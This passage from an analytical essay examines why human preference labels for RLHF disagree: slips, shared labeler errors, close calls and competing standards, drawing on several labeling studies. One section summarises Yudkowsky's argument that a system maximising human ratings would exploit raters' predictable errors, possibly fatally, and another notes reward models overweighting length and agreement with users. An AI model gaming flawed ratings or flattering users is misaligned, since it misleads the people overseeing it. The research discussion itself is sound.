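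Even in this group, it can be hard to tell an error from an unusual preference. In one comparison, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The labeler chose a response that suggested talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs, over one that recommended a large bed and some toys. All eight reward models scored the bed and toys higher, and Yeh and colleagues regard the case as straightforward. The labeler may well have clicked the wrong button, but they may also have enjoyed the joke, and Anthropic had let labelers decide what "helpful" means.

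Agreement among the eight reward models is weaker evidence that a label is wrong than it seems, because the models are not independent. Top reward models typically learn from large preference datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4. If they have all learned to score direct and complete answers highly, they will all disagree with a labeler who prefers playful ones. The judges' written explanations are better evidence, because they can show whether a choice was indefensible or just a matter of taste.

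Yeh and colleagues tried to account for this difference in their cleaning method. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight reward models' scores and kept most of the contested ones, which they took to reflect real variety in what people want. They also removed the comparisons about harm where only one to three models' scores matched the label, because both responses were often bad. In total, they reversed about 7% of the labels and removed about 8%. However, the method uses only the reward models' scores, so it reverses every label in the unanimous group, including those attributed to taste in the hand check.

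A model trained on the cleaned data did as well as or better than one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the judge. This shows that the cleaning moved the model towards a standard that GPT-4o shares with the reward models. That standard may be a good one, but the result would be the same whether the reversed labels were slips or minority views. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on the test set from its own dataset. A cleaned test set is easier to predict because the cleaning has already dealt with many of the labels that a model would get wrong.

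### Reversing labels or deleting them

A better check is to compare the results of reversing the flagged labels with the results of deleting them. If nearly all the flagged labels are mistakes, reversing them should work better, because it corrects the labels without losing the comparisons. If many are close calls or minority views, deleting them should be safer, because reversing them replaces one debatable label with another.

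*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks 13 cleaning methods. It was not designed to answer this question, but it includes the necessary comparisons. Yeh and Li trained the same model on differently cleaned versions of Anthropic's data. A separate reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4o compared them with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. The reward model gave the latter model's responses an average score of 6.00.

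| Reason for flagging a label | Average score, deleted | Average score, reversed | Wins or ties, deleted | Wins or ties, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six reward models reject it | 6.28 | 6.84 | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| More than half of the six reject it | 7.29 | 7.01 | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score | 6.11 | 5.77 | 49% | 57% |
| Reward models trained on the same data support it least | 6.33 | 5.25 | 68% | 52% |

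Reversing labels was better than deleting them on both measures only when all six reward models rejected the label. With looser criteria, deleting usually did better. Deleting also did better with a fifth method, which uses text statistics rather than any judgment of quality. The pattern suggests a small number of real mistakes within a larger set of debatable labels, roughly as the hand check found.

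This evidence is only suggestive. Some of the differences are small, the results come without margins of error, and the final judges were again AI models. On two of the three other datasets in the benchmark, reversing the unanimously rejected labels gave slightly lower scores than deleting them.

The method in the bottom row of the table uses no outside standard. It trains reward models on the dataset and flags the labels that fit their scores worst. A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns the majority's preferences, so labels from a consistent minority will fit badly even if none of them are mistakes. Reversing the flagged labels gave a poor result, as one would expect if many of them came from people who meant what they chose.

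### The estimate that 39% of the labels are noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabeled data, on five preference datasets. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in Anthropic's dataset, or 39%. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier predicts a different label with high confidence. The paper does not describe the classifier used for Anthropic's data.

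A 39% error rate is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic reported. If the labels were wrong that often, researchers who never made a mistake would have agreed with 61% of them, and researchers who erred as often as the labelers would have agreed with 52%. The observed agreement was 63%, so the researchers would have had to be almost perfect at applying a standard that nobody had taught the labelers.

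Another possible explanation is that a label can look wrong even when the comparison was right. The sample size of 321,600 is about twice the number of comparisons that Anthropic collected, so each response was probably a separate sample, labeled "good" if the labeler chose it and "bad" if not. A poor response that beat a worse one would then count as good, and an excellent response that lost to a better one would count as bad.

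A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If labelers never made mistakes and the two responses in each pair were independent draws from one large pool, a response better than 80% of the pool would win 80% of its comparisons and be labeled bad in the other 20%. Averaged over the whole pool, a quarter of the labels would contradict the quality of their response. In practice, both responses answer the same prompt and often come from the same model, so they are usually closer in quality than two random draws, which makes the share higher.

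The results for the other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 1% to 6% of the samples in the three datasets where Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses. It flagged 48% in SHP, which, like Anthropic's dataset, consists of comparisons. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Anthropic's labelers were wrong, and much of it may come from converting comparisons into separate labels.

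Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. The method represents each response as a point, with similar texts close together. It then matches the labels to the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is larger if the two texts are far apart or if the label and the prediction differ. The method leaves the worst-matching part of the data unmatched, and those labels don't affect training. Its mathematical justification assumes that each response has one true score and that similar texts have similar true scores.

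Pan and colleagues tested the method by randomly flipping labels in the three datasets with low noise estimates. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the method predicted the original labels in the test data more accurately than ordinary training did. On one dataset, HelpSteer, the average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063. Because the added errors were random, this is good evidence that the method can remove random errors. The researchers did not test it on labels that people disagreed about for a reason.

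The method would probably do harm on such labels. In the college-admissions chatbot example, 20% of users want to read about the Pell Grant and the rest do not. The minority's labels contradict the majority's on nearly identical texts, and the method treats such contradictions as noise. If it were set to ignore a fifth of the data, it could discard nearly all of the low-income users' labels.

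## Errors that labelers share

Majority voting can make a shared error more common. If 70% of labelers miss a wrong date and prefer the summary that contains it, a majority of three labelers would choose that summary 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84% of the time.

Labelers can disagree with researchers often because they share an error or because they are careless. Distinguishing these explanations requires the agreement rates between two labelers, between two researchers, and between a labeler and a researcher.

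### What three agreement rates can show

If labelers apply the researchers' standard but make more mistakes, a labeler should agree with a researcher more often than with another labeler. If labelers instead agree with each other more than with the researchers, they probably share something that the researchers lack.

A little algebra makes this more precise. For a comparison with two options, let u be the amount by which the labelers' vote share for the first output exceeds one half, and let v be the same amount for the researchers. A vote share of 80% gives 0.3, and a vote share of 40% gives −0.1. After the correction for chance, the expected agreement is 4u² between two labelers, 4v² between two researchers, and 4uv between a labeler and a researcher. If the labelers are just noisier readers of the same standard, u is a fixed fraction of v on every comparison. Averaging over all comparisons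 then gives

corrected labeler–researcher agreement = √(corrected labeler agreement × corrected researcher agreement)

Apart from sampling error, the labeler–researcher rate can't be higher than the right-hand side, which is the geometric mean of the two within-group rates. A clearly lower rate means that the two groups favor different outputs or have strong preferences about different comparisons. The same formula holds with four options, where the chance rate is 25%.

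Uneven carelessness can also lower the labeler–researcher agreement rate somewhat. If labelers follow the standard closely on some posts and guess on others, u is no longer a fixed fraction of v. But as long as labelers are never more consistent than the researchers, they agree with researchers at least as often as with each other, because uv is at least u² whenever u lies between 0 and v. Carelessness alone would therefore put the labeler–researcher rate between the labelers' rate with each other and the geometric mean.

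The formula is related to a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) used the formula in *Cross-replication Reliability* to compare raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who labeled the emotions on faces in the same videos. For sadness, chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest. Agreement between the two cities was 0.47, close to the geometric mean of those figures, so their raters evidently judged sadness in much the same way.

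For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but about zero between them. Raters within each city were fairly consistent, but one city's ratings did not help predict the other's. Hiring more raters in either city alone would not have revealed this. Low agreement between cities can also be mistaken for a cultural difference when agreement within each city is almost as low. For awe, agreement was only 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest, and only 0.12 within each city.

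### The 2019 labels

Ziegler and colleagues published all three rates for two of their tasks. In the sentiment task, labelers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations of a book passage. In the other, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. To check the labels, the researchers sampled 100 queries that five labelers had each answered, and two of the paper's authors answered them too.

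| Task | Two labelers | Two authors | Labeler and author, predicted | Labeler and author, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 38 ± 2% | 62 ± 5% | 47% | 44 ± 5% |
| Reddit summaries | 46 ± 2% | 61 ± 5% | 52% | 38 ± 5% |

The predicted rates come from simple arithmetic on the published ones and do not appear in the paper. For the Reddit summaries, correcting for chance turns 46% into 0.28 and 61% into 0.48. The geometric mean of the two corrected values is just under 0.37, which converts back to about 52%.

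The sentiment labels fit the noise explanation. Labelers agreed with the authors more often than with each other, at a rate only 3 points below the prediction. The Reddit labels do not fit it, because labelers agreed with the authors less often than with each other, at a rate about 14 points below the prediction.

This is fairly good evidence that the labelers shared a departure from the authors' standard, but the sample is small. The margins appear to be standard errors, since they are about the right size for 100 queries per task. If the three rates are independent, the 14-point shortfall is about two and a half standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance. The evidence is weaker if carelessness was uneven, because the observed rate is then only 8 points too low, or about one and a half standard errors. The authors' rate also comes from only two people, who may have shared views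 that the rest of the team did not.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the departure's size. If neither the labelers' nor the authors' preferences varied in strength from post to post, a shortfall of this size would mean that the two groups favored different summaries on about 40% of the posts, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which the authors agreed with labelers on the two tasks, but the table in its appendix gives them as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists each kind of pair separately. If it had the rows for these two kinds of pair swapped, though, the Reddit labels would fit the noise explanation almost exactly, and the sentiment labels would show the shortfall.

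Another finding by Ziegler and colleagues supports the table. Labelers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The researchers had not intended this, and they concluded that the labelers were evaluating something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

Copying may not explain the whole shortfall, however. The 100 queries used only summaries by the original model, which copied much less than the model the researchers later trained on the labels. The original model's summaries were also mostly inaccurate. Of 30 summaries of Reddit posts that the researchers checked, only 6 made no unsupported statements. A labeler who judged summaries by how well they read, without checking them against the post, could easily have chosen a different one than the researchers did.

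The quality control may have made shared errors more common. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. When several of them agreed on a query, Scale used it as a benchmark question, mixed such questions into the freelancers' regular work, and removed freelancers who did poorly on them. This can catch people who guess, but if the trusted labelers shared a habit, it would also have removed people who didn't have that habit. Scale sometimes also checked quality against a small number of the authors' own labels.

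The benchmark questions also used the original model's summaries. As training changed the model, its new summaries began to look different from those in the benchmark. A freelancer who noticed could have answered the benchmark questions carefully and used a shortcut on the rest.

### Labelers trained to agree with the researchers

There is no such shortfall in the 2020 project, where the researchers selected and coached labelers for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. From these rates, the formula predicts that a labeler and a researcher would agree about 72.5% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73%, give or take 3 points.

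The match is less exact than it looks, because the researchers' 73% rate of agreement with each other comes from a different subset of the data, in which the same model wrote both summaries. On that subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. For this to fit the formula, labelers would have had to agree with each other about 82% of the time, a rate Stiennon and colleagues do not report. But the 73% has a margin of 4 points, so a somewhat higher true rate among researchers would also resolve the discrepancy.

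The test could also have missed a moderate shared error. If the labelers as a group had favored the wrong summary on 15% of comparisons, their agreement with the researchers would have been only about 7 points below the prediction, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against a departure as large as the one in 2019 than against a smaller one.

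A change in labelers' preferences is better evidence that the coaching worked. In 2019, labelers preferred the first few sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary of it 97% of the time. In 2020, when labelers judged summaries of posts from the same collection, those made by simple copying did poorly, according to Stiennon and colleagues. The comparisons were not identical, because the researchers had since filtered the collection and kept only human-written summaries of a certain length. But filtering alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

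The results were different for news articles. The 2019 labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary 89% of the time, and the coached labelers of 2020 had the same preference. In 2020 the researchers checked comparisons by hand and generally agreed with the labelers. At least for news, treating the preference for copied text as a mistaken shortcut in 2019 may have come partly from overestimating the human-written summaries.

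Selecting and training labelers to agree with the researchers removes differences between the two groups, but it can't reveal an error that both make. If the researchers tend to overlook a wrong date in a fluent summary, training teaches labelers to overlook it too. All three agreement rates could then be high, and the labeler–researcher rate would match the prediction exactly.

A preference for longer summaries could be an error that labelers share. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over a model trained only on human-written summaries. After they controlled for length, labelers preferred the larger model's summary to a human-written one in about 65% of comparisons, down about 5 points. They consider the right balance between brevity and coverage partly arbitrary, so preferring longer summaries is not clearly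 a mistake. But if it were, measuring labelers' agreement with researchers who had the same preference would not reveal it.

To find an error that both groups make, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on either group's impressions. For example, they could introduce a factual error into a good summary and measure how often people still prefer the altered version to the original. Because the researchers know the right answer in advance, they can detect mistakes even when labelers agree at a high rate.

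The other projects did not publish enough data to apply the test. Anthropic reported only how often labelers agreed with researchers. The two agreement rates in *WebGPT* would fit the noise explanation if the researchers agreed with each other about 75% of the time, but the paper does not report how often they did.

### Whether the reward model learns the errors

If a random 30% of the labels comparing two summaries are wrong, a reward model still scores the better summary higher, by about 0.85 points. If 70% of labelers make the same mistake, the model scores the worse summary higher by the same amount, and collecting more data only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

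Eliezer Yudkowsky bases a much broader argument on this difference in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best way to predict their ratings is then to predict their errors too, so a system that learns accurately from ratings will learn a distorted version of what people want. A system that seeks the highest possible ratings will favor the cases that people rate too highly. He concludes that perfectly maximizing the rewards people assign would kill those people.

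The 2019 project fits the first part of this argument well, because "prefer copied sentences" is a short rule and probably easier to learn from examples than what makes a summary good. The later steps depend on how capable the system is and how strongly it optimizes for the rating. The summarization projects limited that optimization with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Their labels don't show what a far more capable system would do, so they neither confirm nor refute the conclusion about human extinction.

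Defenders of human feedback reply that these errors can be reduced. Much of the practical work in these projects goes into getting people to reward the right thing, and defenders expect labelers with more knowledge, time and pay to make fewer systematic mistakes. AI systems can also help labelers, for example by supplying references for the claims the systems make. The change between 2019 and 2020 is good evidence for this view. Much the same team ran a similar task with more careful instruction and feedback, and most of the visible gap between labelers and researchers disappeared.

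Critics answer that coaching labelers to match the researchers works only where the researchers can recognize a good output themselves. Both sides can accept that better supervision helps with summaries of Reddit posts. They disagree mostly about how much it can help as tasks become harder to judge.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, repeats Yudkowsky's claim that labelers make regular errors and adds that this is true even of those who earn $50 an hour. The post gives no data for this addition.

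*Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides some evidence of shared errors from a different kind of work, in which participants checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants who also had to correct any label they marked as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. The extra work pushed people's mistakes in one direction, although the tendency to save effort by underreporting errors was weak, according to the study. Performance-based payments for the best participants made no meaningful difference.

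This suggests that money alone does not remove shared errors. It is not evidence against better training, because a bonus gives people a reason to do well but no information about what they are missing. The participants' attitudes may have mattered more. Those with more negative views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also made more unnecessary corrections. This finding is less certain because more than half of the participants did not answer the questions about attitudes.

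*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found a shared tendency in a task closer to a preference comparison. Participants read annotations of ableist language by a person and by an AI system. When they judged the annotations sentence by sentence, they agreed with each annotator about 72% of the time. But when they compared the two sets as a whole, 44% preferred the AI's, 23% the person's, and the rest had no preference. The study suggests that the AI's annotations may have seemed more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret.

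About 65% of the participants who had a preference chose the AI. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor the AI's style, even though participants had judged the content about equally good. Whether this is an error depends on the project's goal. Clear formatting helps readers, but if labelers were supposed to judge only the substance, their choices would be systematically biased toward presentation.

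Working conditions can also push labelers' errors in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during the work distort labels systematically, and that the distortion persists through the reward model into later training. For example, if tired labelers tend to choose whichever response is easier to read, long shifts will skew their labels in the same direction rather than only adding random errors.

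Another reply to Yudkowsky's argument is to change what the reward model assumes about labelers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* observes that reward models often put too much weight on length or agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness. It attributes much of this to labelers who can't accurately judge the outputs, for instance because they lack knowledge or time. Its method adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a labeler's choice is likely to match what the labeler really values. In a test where labelers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factuality than models trained with existing methods did.

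This approach requires knowing in advance where labelers are unreliable, so it can't correct an error nobody has noticed. But the regularity of the errors, which is central to Yudkowsky's argument, also makes the approach more promising. Once researchers find an error simple enough to describe in a sentence, they can write instructions against it or adjust for it in training.

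## Close calls, unclear instructions and competing standards

How often two people agreed depended heavily on what they were comparing. In 2020, OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one by the person who wrote the post. The same team made both kinds of comparison and had written the instructions, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the difference.

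### Pairs that are close in quality

When one model writes two summaries of the same post, they tend to be similar in quality, because they differ only through randomness in the model's word choices. Stiennon and colleagues increased this randomness for these comparisons and still found them the most difficult to judge. A model's summary and a human's come from different processes, so one is more often clearly better.

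If every pair of a given kind had the same vote share, 65% agreement would mean a vote of about 77 to 23, and 80% agreement a vote of about 89 to 11. People would then go against the majority twice as often on the harder pairs. But each such label also does less damage there, because the two summaries are closer. In the Bradley-Terry model, where g is the gap between two outputs' scores, a labeler picks the worse output with probability σ(−g) and loses g points of quality by doing so. On average, then,

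loss per label = g × σ(−g)

A vote of 77 to 23 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 points and an average loss of 0.28. A vote of 89 to 11 corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 points and an average loss of 0.23. The average loss never rises above 0.28, whatever the gap. Doubling the number of wrong labels therefore adds very little to the average loss if the labels are wrong because the two responses are close in quality.

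This calculation assumes that all labelers judge quality by the same standard and that the majority's choice is the better one. The 65% and 80% rates are equally consistent with some votes splitting because one summary was more accurate and the other more complete.

### What discussion changed

Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues mention this figure only in passing and do not say how many comparisons it covers. The rise could have at least three explanations, with different implications.

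The discussion may have brought out facts that someone had missed. For example, if a researcher points out that a summary has the wrong person ending the relationship, colleagues will usually agree immediately. In that case, the original disagreement was mostly random error, and several independent labels would have removed much of it.

The researchers may instead have settled a question that the instructions left open, such as how much it matters if a summary of a request for advice leaves out the request. Some of their written rules look like the result of such decisions. On the 1-to-7 accuracy scale, a summary with any unsupported statement, even a minor one, could score at most 5. For news articles, the researchers told labelers to care less about fluent sentences, because the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points. Labelers could not have worked out either rule by reading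 more carefully, and a majority vote would only have shown which convention most of them assumed.

The third explanation is deference. After discussing a comparison, colleagues may agree because one is more senior or more stubborn, in which case the label is no better than before.

The project's other figures are some evidence against the idea that discussion mainly settled conventions. Conventions should carry over to new comparisons, yet the researchers agreed on only 73% of pairs in the main test, even though they had discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions. Either their conventions covered few of the later cases, or most disagreements had another cause. The researchers could test for deference by each judging the discussed pairs again, alone, some weeks later, since people who had merely given way would tend to return to their first choice.

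Missed facts are probably a large part of the answer, because a short conversation fixes those best. Pairs that turned out to be toss-ups would also have dropped out of the count, since the team left out indifferent answers. Still, 95% agreement is high enough to suggest that few disagreements within this team came from deeply held standards, unless people were hiding them out of politeness. We can infer less about the labelers, who were more varied and had no say in what the standard should be.

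### Trading one quality against another

A labeler can be sure how accurate, grammatical and complete each of four summaries is and still not know which is best. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as a reason for the low agreement in their 2019 project. Their labelers often had to choose among summaries that each had some flaw, and the instructions did not say which flaws were worse. Honest labelers, including the researchers, found it hard to be consistent. Dishonest labelers were also hard to catch quickly, because a strange choice might reflect a sincere but unusual view of which flaws were worse.

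The 2020 project's rating scales can illustrate the problem. Suppose summary A contains nothing false (7 for accuracy) but leaves out one important fact (4 for coverage). Summary B covers everything important (7) but adds a small unsupported detail (5). A labeler who gives accuracy a share w of the total weight, and coverage the rest, scores the summaries as follows:

A = 7w + 4(1 − w)

B = 5w + 7(1 − w)

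Response A scores higher whenever accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight. Labelers who agree on all four ratings could still prefer different responses, because some give accuracy 70% of the weight and others 50%. Collecting more labels would only measure how many labelers give accuracy more than 60%.

For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues thought it better to ask a less ambiguous question than to average more answers. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

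Ziegler and colleagues are right that trade-offs between qualities can cause disagreement, but their own results suggest that trade-offs were not the main cause. Their sentiment task, picking the happiest continuation of a passage, involves fewer competing qualities than judging a summary. If trade-offs caused most of the disagreement, the researchers should have agreed more often on sentiment, but their agreement rates on the two tasks were almost the same. The sentiment task had some trade-offs too, since the instructions asked people to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. But a simpler explanation for the similar rates is that the options were close in both tasks, because all four came from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues also note that people who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent still disagree a good deal about similar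 outputs.

The researchers in the 2020 project considered the trade-off between length and coverage in summaries partly arbitrary. In one test, they had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then had other people choose between the original and the edited version. They preferred the edited version 84% of the time, but only 76% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter. Some people probably cared more about the lost detail than the saved words, although a habit of favoring longer text would give the same result.

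A project can also settle a trade-off by telling labelers which criterion to put first. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, but they prioritized helpfulness in training and truthfulness in evaluation. Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement that claims a vitamin cures colds. A persuasive advertisement that makes the claim is more helpful, but one that omits it is more truthful. Labelers who followed the instructions perfectly could have unanimously chosen the persuasive version in training and unanimously rejected it in evaluation. Collecting more training labels would not have reduced this difference.

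### Close calls and opposed preferences in Anthropic's data

Letting labelers answer that neither output is better can separate close calls from opposed preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harm. Their labelers were 33 graduate students in computer science, who had an hour of training and no definition of quality, which resembles Anthropic's approach. Two students judged each comparison, choosing one response or neither and marking whether the better one was a little or much better. At a different time, the same students rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

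In the comparison task, two students gave the same answer 59% of the time. On another 22% of comparisons, one student had a preference and the other did not, and on the remaining 19% they preferred opposite responses. Since 20% of all answers were "neither", both students must have given that answer on about 9% of the comparisons. If students without a preference had been forced to choose and had guessed, a rough estimate is that two students would have agreed about 65% of the time.

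That is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's labelers and researchers, although the match is partly luck, because Anthropic had left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences. Of the roughly 35 percentage points of disagreement in this estimate, about 15 come from guesses on comparisons where at least one student saw no difference, and 19 from opposite preferences. Close calls, as the students reported them, would therefore explain a little under half of the disagreement.

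Most of the other half involved more than small differences. On 13% of all comparisons, the two students preferred opposite responses and at least one considered their choice much better. Either someone had made a mistake or they were judging by different standards.

The students' consistency with themselves helps to decide between these explanations, because a person with firm standards should rarely reverse a preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev checked each student's choices against the preferences implied by the same student's separate ratings. The two matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time. Students therefore contradicted themselves not much less often than they contradicted each other, since two different students preferred opposite responses 19% of the time when comparing and 14% of the time when rating.

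This suggests that many of the opposite preferences were not firmly held. It is an imperfect measure of carelessness, however, because the task changed between the two judgments. Labelers who see two responses together can notice a difference they would miss when reading each one alone. Separate ratings also produce a tie whenever both responses get the same number, which lowers the rate of exact matches.

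Few comparisons caused strong disagreement in both tasks. The overlap was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that the same items were ambiguous both times. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of annotators than on the items. Two judgments per item are too few to support this conclusion. Suppose that half of the comparisons are hard in both formats, and that each hard comparison produces a strong disagreement one time in four. About 13% of items would then show strong disagreement in each format, and the overlap would be 0.25, even though the same items are hard in both. The observed overlap is about twice what chance would produce, so the items clearly matter to some extent.

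### How often principles conflict

Another approach is to look for conflicts between principles in the responses themselves. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles from an earlier project, including being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed it better, or whether there was no clear difference.

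At least two principles favored different responses in only 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favored a response or all the principles that did favored the same one. In Anthropic's data, 28.9% of labels went against the principles when these agreed, about twice the rate in the later dataset. Such labels should be rare if conflicts between principles caused most of the disagreement.

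"Arbitrary," Buyl and colleagues' term for such labels, is too strong. If GPT-4o finds a difference between two responses on only one of the 21 principles, that principle counts as a consensus, and a label that goes against it counts as arbitrary. Anthropic's labelers had never seen the list of principles. The consensus also comes from GPT-4o's own judgments about each principle, so one would expect GPT-4o to agree with it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which response was better overall, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time.

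The 15 to 20% also depends on the number of principles. A longer list would leave fewer pairs on which no principle favors a response, but it would probably also produce more conflicts. The study therefore gives no direct estimate of how much disagreement comes from competing standards. It shows that many puzzling labels in Anthropic's data fall outside the obvious conflicts, such as those between being helpful and avoiding harm. Some are probably slips. In others, both responses may have been bad, as Yeh and colleagues often found when they checked comparisons about harm by hand.

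When principles conflicted, the labels were most consistent with the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They were least consistent with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This order fits a task about harm, but no principle prevailed every time. Each comparison has only one label, so the inconsistency could come from individual labelers wavering between principles, or from labelers each applying a firm order that others did not share.

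### Causes of disagreement in later datasets

The most detailed classification of reasons for disagreement is in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied two later datasets. Four people judged each pair of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people scored each response in HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people preferred different responses and at least one person had more than a slight preference.

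The 39% is not comparable to the roughly one quarter of comparisons on which two labelers disagreed in the early projects, because with four judges, one dissenter is enough for a pair to count. If every judge independently made an error 17% of the time, the rate that would explain the 2020 summarization labels, at least one of four would dissent on about 52% of pairs. The share of pairs on which people strongly preferred opposite responses is more telling. It was 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, and closeness in quality is a poor explanation for such disagreement.

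To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
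| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

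The examples make these causes plausible. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the model gave one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One response described what such a server is good at, and the other displayed a command prompt. The user could have wanted either, and even a larger group of labelers could not know which without asking.

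Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' errors, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of them. The second claim has better evidence than the first. The researchers worked out the causes by examining the responses, and their list has no category for a labeler who misread or clicked the wrong button. (The "errors" in the table are errors in the responses, which people may miss or weigh differently.) If a labeler made such a mistake on a pair with one long and one short answer, the pair would most likely count as a disagreement about length.

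A comparison group of pairs on which everyone agreed would have helped. Those pairs may differ in length or format just as often, and if so, these differences explain little of the disagreement. The researchers' own agreement about the causes was moderate, with a chance-corrected score just under 0.6.

These percentages also do not transfer well to the early datasets. The 2020 summaries were at most 48 tokens long, roughly 35 words, so they had little room for headings or lists, and labelers never had to choose between a short answer and an essay. Disagreements about refusals do not arise in summarization. They are more relevant to Anthropic's comparisons about harm, and MultiPref reuses some of those prompts with newer responses. Unclear requests also affected InstructGPT, but probably less than they might have, because its labelers skipped the most confusing prompts.

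### Whether experts agree more

Labelers might disagree because they know too little about the subject. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this in mental health, where good judgment is especially important. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide with eight safety and quality factors to rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages from people in distress. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it.

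The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30, below 0.40, a common minimum for acceptable reliability. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, for which guidelines are less prescriptive.

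The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so random slips do not explain the differences well. In interviews, one described putting safety first, another giving more weight to keeping the person engaged, and a third drawing on the person's cultural background. A response that gives a crisis line's number and ends the conversation could seem responsible under the first approach and harmful under the second. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches none of the three approaches.

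However, the low scores probably exaggerate how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed on simple comparisons. Someone who rates every response a point and a half lower than a colleague will still prefer the same response in every pair. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues initially asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good labelers often used the scale differently. Reliability also looks worse when the responses are similar in quality, because there is less real variation to detect.

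With only three raters, the study can show that experts sometimes disagree for principled reasons, but not how common this is among psychiatrists. It also does not measure how people judged Reddit summaries in 2020. But it weakens the assumption that more expertise would have made the early labelers agree more, particularly on Anthropic's comparisons about harm, where a cautious response and an engaging one may both be defensible.

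## Held-out labelers and stable differences between people

If labelers apply different standards, a model trained on one group's choices may suit that group and few other people. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in two ways with InstructGPT. They had new labelers judge the finished models, and they measured how well reward models predicted the choices of labelers excluded from their training data.

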